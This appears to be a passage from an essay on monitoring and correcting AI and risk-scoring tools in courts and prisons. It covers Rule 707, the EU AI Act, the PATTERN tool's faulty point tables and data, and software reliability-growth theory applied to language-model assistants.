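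National rulemaking has been much slower. The main federal proposal, Rule of Evidence 707, would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that someone applied those methods reliably to the case. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces its progress:

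| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The evidence rules committee votes 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The public comments on it |
| May 2026 | The committee discusses "greater overall concerns" |
| June 2026 | The committee above it sends the proposal back for more study |

Some critics said the rule was too broad and could make it harder to use ordinary location data or surveillance footage. Others said it was too narrow because it wouldn't help when a party denied having used AI. Some were also concerned about the cost of experts for people with little money. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that the committee declined to publish a separate proposal on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or sound made with AI.

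The committee wanted more information first. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that it was studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organizing a symposium of litigators and technology professionals. Mondaq mentions a survey in which 15 judges had encountered deepfake issues. If this is the same survey, fewer than 2% of the judges had encountered them, which is a fair argument for waiting. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* suggests the delay could become permanent, since officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

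Proposed Rule 707 wouldn't have covered judges' own tools in any case. A company that offered an AI analysis of its contract as evidence would have had to show that the method was reliable, but a judge could put the same contract into the same software in her chambers without having to show this.

States have moved faster on that question. California requires its courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI, and most of its trial courts now have one. The Judicial Council of California's *Council Receives Preview of New Model Policy* (2025) explains that each court may adopt or modify a model policy. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) has announced an 18-member standing committee to study risks, develop safeguards and report regularly. Policies and committees can set good conditions for using a tool, but courts won't know its error rate unless someone is assigned to measure it.

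### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by giving specific people the job of monitoring and correcting a tool. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the developer intends it to help judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to particular facts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the developer, and others fall on the deployer, here the court.

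- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The court must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Monitoring.** The provider must collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. The court must monitor it too, and suspend its use if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
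- **Incident reports.** The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A court that finds one must inform the provider immediately.
- **Reassessment.** The provider must assess the system again after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

These duties were set to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, they don't require anyone to report or repair a court tool's failures.

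The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. Software that removes names from published rulings clearly qualifies. A tool that summarizes briefs might not, even if its vendor says it does, because a summary that leaves out the plaintiff's best argument could easily change the result.

The reporting duty can leave out faults that need repair. Breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a detention based on a false record might well qualify. If the judge notices the false record in time, there may be no breach to report, but the fault is the same and the next judge may miss it. The provider's monitoring plan would have to collect these near misses separately.

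Reassessment guards against careless repairs, although providers of judicial tools carry it out themselves, without an outside body. It could discourage useful repairs if providers find it expensive. The Act reduces this risk for systems that continue to learn after release, since changes the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. As adopted in 2024, it also exempted systems already on the market before the duties begin, unless their providers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For a few years, a provider might avoid the duties by leaving an old design unchanged.

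Brazil has a scheme similar to the EU's, according to Ferrari and colleagues. It forbids some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others it classes as high-risk.

### How hidden failures and abandoned tools go uncorrected

Maintainers can repair a fault only if news of a failure reaches them. Suppose judges use a tool for 2,000 drafts a year, and a fault spoils one draft in 500. That makes four failures a year. If judges catch half of them and report 80% of those they catch, each failure has a 40% chance of reaching the maintainers. The chance that they hear of at least one during the year is

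1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ = 87%

Suppose judges fear embarrassment and report only 10% of the errors they catch. Each failure then has a 5% chance of reaching the maintainers, and the chance that they hear of any failure falls to 19%. The tool is as bad as before, but over five years the maintainers now get an average of one report instead of about eight. An official who looked only at the number of reports would conclude that the tool had greatly improved.

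Abandoning the tool also stops the reports. If a court drops it after its first failure, no more litigants there are at risk from it, which is an advantage over concealment. The maintainers may repair the fault that caused that failure. But they learn nothing from that court about other faults, and the court can't find out whether the repair worked.

Fear that a tool will be abandoned can also lead people to hide its errors. Dietvorst and his coauthors note that people are much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. A vendor that understands this has a reason to keep its test results private, especially if competitors do the same, and so does a court official who has spent $300,000 on a pilot. Publishing the error rate of judges who work without the tool might make the tool's rate look less alarming. The experiments suggest that even this might not be enough, since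 many people rejected a model after seeing it outperform them.

A court can avoid both problems if, after a serious failure, it withdraws the tool from live cases but keeps testing it on decided ones, and states in advance what results would allow it back into use. Neals's chambers could have done this, but a single judge's staff would hardly have the time, so a court system is better suited to the work.

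Failures can also stay hidden without anyone meaning to hide them. Because Los Angeles and Riverside don't require courts to disclose partial AI use, a lawyer who finds that a ruling omits a precedent may have no reason to suspect the software. She can appeal or ask the judge to correct the ruling, but even if the ruling changes, the software may keep the same fault unless the judge traces the error to it and reports the problem.

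## What happened when a federal risk tool was repaired by hand

The best-documented repair of a risk score took place in American federal prisons, where the law requires the government to review its tool every year and publish the results. The tool is called PATTERN, for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Less than a year after it came into use, two outside reviewers found faults in its point tables and the data behind them. The corrections moved about a tenth of prisoners to a different risk level but did not make the tool noticeably better at predicting who would reoffend.

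Prison staff, not judges, use PATTERN. Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners can earn credits toward earlier release by taking part in approved programs. According to the *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, an eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation. Prisoners at minimum or low risk earn another five days if their risk hasn't risen over two consecutive assessments. Over a year of steady participation, a low-risk prisoner can therefore earn about 180 days of credit, compared with about 120 for a medium-risk prisoner.

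PATTERN's history is still relevant to court tools because it was built from past cases, much as the PSA was. A court's risk score could easily have the same faults, and if its maker kept the method secret, as the maker of COMPAS does, nobody outside the company could look for them.

### Two versions in six months

Congress allowed 210 days to develop and release the tool, and a partial government shutdown used up some of them. The National Institute of Justice hired three researchers in April 2019, and the first version came out that July. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives these dates and describes how the researchers worked.

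The tool's developers had records on 222,970 people who left federal prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They fitted the tool on the first five years and tested it on the last two. Their method, boosted regression, fits a model in many rounds, keeping the facts that help it predict and dropping the rest. They produced four separate tools, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one predicts any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years, and the other predicts an arrest for violence. A prisoner's overall risk level is the higher of the two levels from that pair.

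The researchers then turned the weights into whole points. For example, age had a weight of 0.07 in the men's general tool, so each step down through the six age groups adds 7 points, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26.

After two public listening sessions, the Justice Department removed two items that people believed made racial disparities worse: the prisoner's age at the start of his criminal record and whether he had surrendered voluntarily. The department also added the time since his last misconduct report and counted more kinds of programs. Staff began using the revised tool, version 1.2, in January 2020. Its AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as before.

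### Wrong numbers in the point tables

In August 2020, the institute hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to carry out the first annual review. They went through the developers' data, program files and documentation, and found that the government had published three wrong rows of points and one wrong cut-off, and that staff were using them.

Two of the wrong rows concerned the time since a prisoner's last serious misconduct report. The men's violence tool listed 0, 2, 4 and 6 points instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the women's general tool had the opposite mistake. The two tools are in neighboring columns of the table, so someone may have swapped their points. The third wrong row doubled the points for criminal history in the women's violence tool, listing 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10.

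A prisoner could lose credits because of the doubled row. One hypothetical prisoner is a 45-year-old woman with 11 criminal history points, an act of serious violence in the past five years, a high school diploma and no need for drug treatment. She has had no misconduct reports and hasn't yet completed any programs.

| Recorded fact | Points in the wrong table | Points in the right table |
|---|---|---|
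| Age 41 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Criminal history of 10 to 12 points | 16 | 8 |
| Serious violence in past five years | 7 | 7 |
| No drug treatment need | −3 | −3 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |
| Risk level | Medium | Low |

Medium risk starts at 20 points on this tool. Her 31 points on the general tool is the highest score that still counts as low risk, so the wrong row alone makes her medium risk overall.

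The wrong cut-off did less harm because minimum and low risk both earn credits at the higher rate. The published range for minimum risk on the general tool ran up to 10 points instead of 8, so it included men with 9 or 10 points who should have been rated low risk.

The corrected tables also seem to contain an error. They list 33 as the highest possible score on the women's violence tool, but the largest numbers in its column add up to 43. The error is harmless because every score from 26 up means high risk, but it shows how easily mistakes get into tables that people copy by hand.

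### Wrong measurements in the data

The other faults were harder to see because they were in the data the developers had used to calculate the weights. Staff mostly scored prisoners according to the published descriptions, but the developers' program files had measured something else.

- **Programs.** The item was supposed to count completed programs, but the data counted programs a prisoner had merely taken part in.
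- **Prison work.** A job in UNICOR, the federal prison industries, should count as one work program. The data counted each day of it as a separate program, so two days were enough to reach the top category.
- **Drug treatment.** People who had completed both residential and nonresidential treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind, which is worth less.
- **Age.** The data used a person's age at release, while staff use the age at assessment.
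- **Other dates.** The developers also measured 11 more items at release that staff have to score at the latest assessment.

For a misconduct item, version 1.2's data included every report from the current prison term, but staff counted only those from the past ten years. Staff also counted misconduct in pretrial detention, which the data left out.

The age fault shows why such mismatches matter. A man who enters prison at 24 and will leave at 31 gets 35 points for age at his first assessment, but the developers derived those points from men who were under 26 when they left. Men in the data who left at 31 got only 21 points. The 14-point difference is larger than the whole range for medium risk, which ran from 31 to 43.

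One badly measured fact can also distort the weights of the others. If finishing a program predicts good behavior but starting one doesn't, mixing the two makes finishing look less predictive than it is. The regression may then shift some of the weight to facts that often go with finishing, such as a high school diploma. The later correction is consistent with this. On the men's general tool, the score for completing four to ten programs went from −6 points to −9, while the score for a diploma went from −4 to −2. Other corrections were made at the same time, so this may not be the whole reason.

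### Why reading the code worked

The published reviews credit the discovery to Hester and Labrecque's examination of the files, not to staff or prisoners noticing bad results. This isn't surprising, because a medium rating looks plausible for a woman with a long record, and nobody can check a three-year prediction until three years after she leaves prison.

The developers' own test could not reveal the data faults either, because they had measured the test cases in the same faulty way. The AUCs looked excellent despite the faults. The faults also remained after an independent committee of experts had asked a long round of questions.

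This is a problem for the gradual plan, which relies on failures in use to lead maintainers to faults. A court or prison using PATTERN might have waited years for a failure that exposed the faults. Outsiders paid to read the data and code found them within months, but they needed access that a commercial vendor may refuse. This method would also work less well for a language-model assistant, because nobody can understand the model's weights by reading them line by line.

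### Who changed risk level

To measure the effect, Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and reran the regression on the original training sample. This changed 37 of the 60 weights (15 items in each of four tools). They then scored everyone in federal prison on November 28, 2020 with both versions. The overall risk level differed for 10.9% of the 122,891 men and 9.8% of the 7,778 women.

Among the men, 2,337 moved from low risk to medium or high and 2,793 moved from medium to low, so 5,130 in total crossed the threshold that matters for credits. Among the women, 248 moved up across it and 100 moved down. Most changes were small, and only two men moved by two levels.

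Prisoners moved both up and down partly because of the method. The reviewers chose new cut-offs that kept the share of prisoners at each level about the same, so roughly as many people had to move down as up. The figure of 5,130 is the number of men whose results depended on the faults. Nobody yet knew which of them would reoffend, so it can't be taken as the number of men the old tool was wrong about.

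Mistakes by staff affected even more people. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that when the Bureau of Prisons compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program, more than 20% didn't match. Staff had entered only the final level into the computer, so the bureau had to collect paper forms to find out why. Mismatches were most common in complicated items such as misconduct and programs.

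The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. This probably improved consistency more than any change to the weights did, and it supports the PSA's rule against calculating scores by hand. But automated software can still define an input differently from the data used to build the model. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) notes that the bureau still counts people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as participants, although the developers didn't. Counting them this way lowers their score on the women's general tool by 3 points.

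### What happened to people already scored

The first edition of the January 2021 review contained a promise that the bureau would reassess 14,170 prisoners, everyone whose level differed between version 1.2 and the corrected version. A revised edition reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the wrong point tables and cut-off. The stated reason was that the attorney general had not yet approved the new weights.

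The bureau was due to finish these reassessments by the end of February 2021. It corrected its scoring sheets and called the result version 1.2-R, but kept the old weights. The department wanted to consult its expert committee and others before changing the weights, and formally adopted new ones, as version 1.3, in April 2022. For about 15 months, the bureau rated prisoners with weights that the department knew came from faulty data.

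Waiting was defensible because a rushed change could have introduced new faults, and prisoners might have changed level twice in a year. The department also pointed out that the pandemic had stopped many programs, so prisoners had little chance to earn credits. But the bureau had used PATTERN scores as one factor in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic. A wrong score could therefore have kept someone in prison at a dangerous time, and rescoring them in 2021 would have been too late to prevent that.

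The law is still unsettled on whether prisoners can go to court over credits they should have received. The Supreme Court heard arguments on that question in *Maxwell v. Dinis* on November 2, 2026 (Newland, 2026, *Justices Must Untangle Habeas Issues In First Step Act Case*).

A correct risk level doesn't guarantee that a prisoner's credits will be applied, either. *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), published by the advocacy site BOP Reform, quotes a federal audit of 29,934 people who became eligible to use their credits in 2024. For 71% of them, the Bureau of Prisons did not apply all the credits they had earned toward a move to a halfway house or home confinement.

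### Accuracy before and after

The new weights did not improve the AUC. The figures for version 1.3 below use each person's last assessment before release.

| Tool | Version 1.2, developers' figures | Version 1.3, people who left in fiscal 2014–15 | Version 1.3, people who left in fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 0.79 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Men, violence | 0.78 | 0.767 | 0.770 |
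| Women, any reoffending | 0.78 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Women, violence | 0.77 | 0.750 | 0.745 |

The last column comes from different people, so its lower numbers don't show that the repair made the tool worse. An AUC depends partly on how varied the group is, and policing and the prison population had changed since 2015. The middle column is a closer comparison because the developers had also held back for testing people who left prison in fiscal 2014 and 2015. But the old data recorded programs and misconduct up to the day of release, which gave the tool more recent information than staff would have had at the last assessment, so the figures for version 1.2 may have been slightly too good.

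Changing most of the weights had little effect on the AUC because the AUC depends on the ranking of all possible pairs, and a man who moves from 29 points to 33 passes only the people in between. He still ranks below nearly everyone at high risk, but he could lose a third of his credits because of those four points. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the faults hardly mattered.

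The risk levels separate people well. Among men who left prison in fiscal 2019, 9.6% of those at minimum risk reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high. But the tool predicts less well early in a sentence, when prisoners start earning credits, with AUCs for three-year outcomes between 0.717 and 0.748 at the first assessment.

When setting the new points, the reviewers also rounded very small regression weights up to 0.01 so that those facts would stay in the tool. In the men's violence tool, the number of misconduct reports had a weight of 0.001, so it now counts about ten times as much as it did in the regression. This adds at most 3 points, but the reviewers chose the increase by hand rather than deriving it from past cases.

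### Racial differences that remained

Black men who left prison in fiscal 2019 were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score on the general tool, so the tool overstated their risk compared with white men's. It understated the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points. But Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score on the violence tool.

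The National Institute of Justice wrote that version 1.3 "neither exacerbated nor solved" these problems. The reviewers got similar results when they ran the same test on the data for version 1.2, so the faults they had corrected can't have been the main cause of the problems.

For Black men, the difference on the general tool has grown. It wasn't statistically significant among those who left prison in fiscal 2014 and 2015, but it reached 2 points for the 2016 group and 3 for the 2017 group, and later rose above 6. Changes in whom the police arrest could explain part of the increase, because the tool counts arrests rather than convictions. In September 2023 the bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley on measuring reconviction instead. Even with better data, the department would have to choose among measures of fairness that conflict when groups reoffend at different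 rates.

### A policy change in the same month

In April 2022, the attorney general also raised the line between low and medium risk on the general tools. For men, the highest low-risk score went from 32 to 39. This made more prisoners eligible for the extra credits and reduced the racial gap in eligibility. The government now classed a man with 35 points as low risk, though he was just as likely to reoffend as before, so the change did not repair a fault.

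The new cutoff reduced one kind of error but increased another. With the old cutoff, the men's general tool put 36% of those who did not reoffend in the higher-risk group, according to a test on people released in fiscal 2014 and 2015. With the new cutoff, the figure was 29% for people released in 2019. The share of reoffenders whom the tool put in the lower-risk group rose from 21% to 30%. The groups differ here too, but raising the cutoff would be expected to have this effect. Among men who did not reoffend, the tool still put 41% of Black men in the higher-risk group, compared with 19% of white men.

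The new weights and the new cutoff were introduced together, so a prisoner whose risk level fell that spring might have benefited from either one. Automated scoring was also only eight months old. Officials therefore couldn't tell whether the repair had worked from the number of prisoners who became eligible for extra credits.

### Reviews since August 2024

The law calls for a review every year, but the gaps between reviews have grown. Reviews came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The Federal Bureau of Prisons website lists the August 2024 review first, and no later review or version of the tool appears to be public.

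The bureau still relies on the risk levels. Since September 30, 2026, prisoners have been able to earn credits from the start of their prison term instead of from their arrival at their assigned prison. Those at minimum or low risk still qualify for the higher rate, according to National Herald's *US expands prison time credits, opening door to earlier release for thousands*.

The tests of version 1.3 have also not been fully independent. Hester and Labrecque found the faults, led the work on the new version and then tested it. With Gwinn, they also wrote *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (2023), which the Justice Department's online library calls the first external validation of PATTERN. They have published results that count against the tool, including the growing racial difference, which is a good reason to trust them. But people who build a tool can easily miss their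 own mistakes, as the first developers did.

All the published tests also applied the tool to people who left prison before staff began using it. The National Institute of Justice expected the next review to cover people who left between October 2019 and September 2020, some of whom staff had scored before release. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed both early releases and arrests.

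## Whether repeated correction adds up to reliability

PATTERN has had one thorough repair of its weights. Under the gradual plan, a court would repair its tool many times, and supporters expect the tool to fail less often after each repair. Engineers who study software reliability have worked out when to expect this. Their results are encouraging for the hand-written parts of a court tool, but much less so for the language model inside it.

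### One correction cycle

In a hypothetical example, a county court uses a language-model assistant to draft orders in eviction cases. Until December, a statute required landlords to give tenants 14 days' notice. The legislature then repealed it and required 30 days. In March, the assistant drafts an order approving an eviction on 14 days' notice. The judge notices the error and corrects the order, but this does not fix the assistant.

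When she reports the error, the software saves her question, the passages it retrieved, the draft, her correction and the version number. Without the passages, nobody could tell later whether the search or the model caused the error.

A maintainer then tries to reproduce the failure on the same version. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so he asks the question 20 times and gets the wrong notice period 13 times. If he had asked only once, he might have seen a correct answer and closed the report.

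To find the fault, he gives the model the new statute by hand. It now answers correctly every time, so the problem must lie in the search results. These rank the old statute first and the new one eleventh, with no date on either, and the model receives only the top ten passages.

He adds start and end dates to every statute and makes the search skip any that weren't in force on the day of the notice. Deleting the old statute would be easier, but it still governs notices that landlords served before the repeal. The date check also covers other repealed statutes that nobody has reported. An instruction never to cite the 14-day rule would have stopped this failure without fixing the search.

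Next he reruns 400 decided eviction cases for which lawyers have checked the right answers. He compares the two versions case by case, because a version that corrects 12 answers but gets 5 previously correct ones wrong has a better average and still needs work.

For a month, the new version drafts an order in every live case. Judges don't see the drafts, and lawyers compare them with the rulings afterwards. The court then releases the new version, tells judges what has changed and keeps the old version in case it has to go back. The maintainer also searches the logs for earlier orders that relied on the repealed statute, because the repair doesn't help tenants who have already lost their homes.

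### Where a hand repair can act

Some repairs are much more contained than others.

| Part of the tool | Example of a repair | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Coding of facts | Stop counting hearings missed while in jail | Scores of people with such a hearing |
| Score rule | Cut the points for a pending charge from 3 to 2 | Scores of people with a pending charge |
| Document collection | Add an end date to a repealed statute | Answers to questions whose search finds it |
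| Instructions | Tell the model to say which date's law it applied | Possibly every answer |
| Citation check | Block drafts that apply a statute after its repeal | Only the drafts it blocks |
| Learned weights | Train the model further on corrected answers | Possibly every answer |

Before changing a score rule, a maintainer can list everyone whose score will change. Instructions are easy to read, but nobody can work out in advance how adding a sentence to them will affect every answer.

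Weights are even harder to correct. Even a small language model has billions of them, and no single weight holds the notice period for evictions. To correct the model, the maintainer trains it on examples of the right answer, and an algorithm slightly adjusts many weights that also help produce answers on other subjects, so the effects are difficult to predict. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites research showing that adding training data can lower a model's overall accuracy. Training on the same data in a different order can also produce a substantially different model.

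A citation check avoids this problem because it is a small, separate program. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend putting safety-critical functions in simple parts that are as separate as possible from everything else, so that people can understand and test them. A court could follow this advice by writing such checks outside the model rather than trying to train the model never to make the mistake.

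### How fast the failure rate has to fall

It may seem impossible to predict the reliability of a tool whose faults nobody has found yet. But Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit that requires only the number of faults and the amount of use. They make three assumptions:

1. Removing a fault doesn't affect the others or add new ones.
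2. The mix of cases stays the same.
3. Whenever a fault causes a failure, someone notices and removes the fault immediately.

Let p be the chance that a particular fault causes a failure in the next case. The chance that it goes unnoticed through T cases is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is never more than e^(−pT). A fault can cause further failures only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T cases is at most

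p × e^(−pT)

Frequent faults make this small because they are almost certainly gone by then. Rare faults also make it small because they hardly ever cause a failure. To find the worst value in between, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

e^(−pT) × (1 − pT) = 0, so p = 1/T

Putting this back into the formula gives 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that on average, whatever its frequency, so N faults together contribute at most

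N/(eT)

With 50 faults and 10,000 cases of use, the limit is 50/27,183, or 1.8 failures per 1,000 cases. The contribution of a single fault after 10,000 cases looks like this:

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance it is still there | Failures it adds per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 cases | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 cases | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 cases | 99% | 1 |

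The tool would reach the limit only if all 50 faults caused a failure exactly once in 10,000 cases. Real faults vary much more in how often they cause failures. A later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003), argues that the limit is typically two or three times too pessimistic for complex software. For the court tool, that would mean between 0.6 and 0.9 failures per 1,000 cases.

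The theory fits industrial data reasonably well. For one type of telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the guaranteed minimum. For another program, it occasionally fell below the minimum, perhaps because people had started using the program in new ways. These weren't pure predictions, because the researchers had to estimate the number of faults in each system as about one and a half times the number already found.

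### Failures that nobody reports

The third assumption is clearly false in a court. A judge may not notice the wrong notice period, or may correct it without telling anyone, and a report may lead only to a patch that leaves the fault in place. Let r be the chance that a failure leads to the removal of its fault. If judges notice half of the failures and report 40% of those, and half of the reports lead to a real repair, then

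r = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

In each case, the fault now has a chance of only rp of causing a failure that leads to its removal. The chance that it is still there after T cases is at most e^(−rpT), so its expected contribution is at most

p × e^(−rpT)

The worst value is now p = 1/(rT), and the limit for N faults becomes

N/(erT)

At r = 0.1, that is 18 failures per 1,000 cases instead of 1.8. The court would need 100,000 cases to bring the rate back down to 1.8. Bishop and Bloomfield get the same result by assuming that a fault must cause d = 1/r failures before anyone corrects it.

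This limit applies to the tool's drafts before the judge corrects them, so the final rulings will contain fewer errors. But r varies between faults. For example, 40 of the 50 faults might produce errors that judges easily see, such as false quotations, and have an r of 0.8. The other ten might make the search miss relevant cases, which judges rarely notice, and have an r of 0.02. After 10,000 cases, the limit would be 1.8 per 1,000 for the 40 visible faults and 18 per 1,000 for the ten hidden ones. Correction would mostly remove the errors that judges were already catching, and the remaining failures would be those most likely to get into a ruling.

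### How many faults a language model has

The limit is useful only if N, the number of faults, is reasonably small. For ordinary programs, engineers can estimate N from the length of the code and experience with similar products. A points table with 15 rows can't have very many faults.

It isn't clear how to count a language model's faults. If it confuses "notice" with "service" in eviction cases and makes a similar mistake in tax cases, that could be one fault or two. Suppose it has 5,000 small weaknesses, each affecting a different kind of question. Even if someone removed every weakness the first time it caused a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 cases would be 184 per 1,000. With 50,000 weaknesses, the limit would be more than one failure per case, which would give the court no information about the model's reliability.

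Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults. Correcting them wouldn't change the failure rate, because each correction would remove an infinitely small part of the problem. No language model is quite like that, since one kind of mistake can recur in many cases. But the comparison suggests supporters of the gradual plan would have to show that a limited number of faults, which maintainers can remove, cause most of a language-model assistant's failures.

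The missing dates in the eviction example fit this description, because one repair to the document collection fixed the answers to every question about repealed statutes. If the model had instead misread a passage because of an unusual phrase, correcting that answer might not have helped with the next unusual phrase.

### Faults that rarely show

In 1984, E. N. Adams published a study of faults in large IBM software systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of these faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Removing such a fault barely helps an individual user, and if the repair introduces a fault that causes an error once a year, the program becomes much worse.

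The number of repairs is a poor measure of progress because frequent faults tend to appear first, so early repairs help the most. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with estimates of the average time to the next failure of a command and control system during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A court that sees its decision aid improve sharply in the first year shouldn't expect as much improvement in the second.

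Courts might also do better to share a tool, because together they would find rare faults sooner. If ten courts each use the same version for 10,000 cases and report failures to the same maintainers, T is 100,000. A fault that shows once in 50,000 cases would probably go unseen for years in one court, but the ten courts together would expect to see it twice. They would lose much of this advantage if each court had its own version. Hatherley points out that when different sites update their copies of a tool separately, the copies can also give different answers to identical cases. In courts, that would bring back some of the inconsistency these tools were meant to reduce.

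### Why a clean test is not enough

A court might prefer to skip this theory and simply test the tool. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the tool handles n cases without a failure, the court can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A test of 300 cases without a failure supports a rate below 1%, and a test of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. If each case takes a lawyer an hour, the larger test would take one lawyer about a year and a half.

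Many good tools would fail a test that requires 3,000 cases without an error. A tool that errs once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a good chance, a tool needs an error rate well below the one the court wants to establish.

The 3/n bound assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they notice only half, a clean result supports only a failure rate below 6/n. If they notice a tenth, as might happen when the error is a missing case, the bound rises to 30/n, and the 3,000-case test can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%.

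Each change to the tool also weakens the evidence from its past cases. If the maintainers repair the tool after a failure, the earlier cases are still good evidence about the parts they left alone, but not about whether the repair added a fault. Littlewood and Strigini write that the only way to be confident it didn't seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Starting with no opinion about a program, they calculate that after any period without failures, there is an even chance that it will run equally long again before its first failure. A month without failures after a repair would therefore be a reason to expect only about another month.

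A system's failure record can still help in assessing a later version, and Littlewood, Salako and colleagues have developed a conservative method for using it this way. But the more a court changes the system, the less the old record can contribute.

A good record of repairs also helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a software development method will succeed next time, after n successes in n attempts and with no prior knowledge of the method, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to repairs, this means that after 18 good ones in a row, the next still has a 5% chance of being bad.

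### Repairs that add faults

According to Bishop and Bloomfield, one bad repair does limited damage in the long run. If it adds a fault after t cases, that fault contributes at most 1/(e(T − t)), a limit that also falls with further use. In an experiment on programs with 31 known faults, only one result fell far outside the predicted range. It came from a bad correction and had little effect on later progress.

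A steady stream of bad repairs is another matter. Imagine a new version every 1,000 cases, each of which adds one fault. After 100 versions, the newest of these faults has been through 1,000 cases, the one before it 2,000, and so on. Their combined limit is

(1/e) × (1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + … + 1/100,000) = 1.9 per 1,000

By then, the limit for the original 50 faults has fallen to 0.2 per 1,000. After 100 rounds of correction, the court's overall limit is still about 2.1 per 1,000, slightly higher than the theoretical limit of 1.8 after 10,000 cases with perfect repairs. Even that limit assumes that someone notices and removes every new fault the first time it appears. At r = 0.1, the limit for the added faults alone would be 19 per 1,000.

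Something similar seems to happen in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after many fixes, at which point the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

A change in the law can introduce faults even when the software stays the same. When the 14-day rule expired, an answer that had been correct on Friday was wrong on Monday. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit doesn't cover such faults unless the court counts each change in the law as a new fault and measures time for that fault from the date of the change.

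### A different mix of cases

The limit also depends on what the tool has been used for. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how the limit changes when the mix of uses changes. His example is a program with a shared section and two branches, all the same length and equally likely to contain faults. In testing, 99% of runs go down one branch and 1% down the other. If later use divides evenly between the branches, the limit immediately becomes 17 times higher, because few test runs could have exposed faults in the neglected branch.

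For a court, the busy branch might be eviction cases and the neglected one pension cases. A limit of 1.8 failures per 1,000 would rise to about 32 as soon as the court used the tool equally for both. The Los Angeles pilot would face the same problem if it extended its tool beyond civil motions.

Bishop also shows that dividing the tests evenly between the two branches would have avoided the jump, because no change in the mix could then have raised the limit. His result holds exactly only for very simple programs, but it gives courts good reason to test rare case types more heavily than their share of the caseload would justify.

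### When an update changes the model

Court assistants such as JudgeGPT and Learned Hand use language models from outside companies, which regularly replace them. An older study, *MUSCLE* (2024), found that such updates can worsen many answers that used to be right. The rate of worsened answers was above 60% in some updates, though in summarizing tasks even a small drop in the score could count. The smaller the overall improvement, the more answers got worse. The researchers reduced the damage by training a small compatibility add-on for the model.

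More recent models still have the problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of old and new versions of freely available models. The new versions were between 4 and 29 percentage points more accurate on average. Yet on one set of programming problems, they failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old versions had solved, or at least 8%, though the samples were small.

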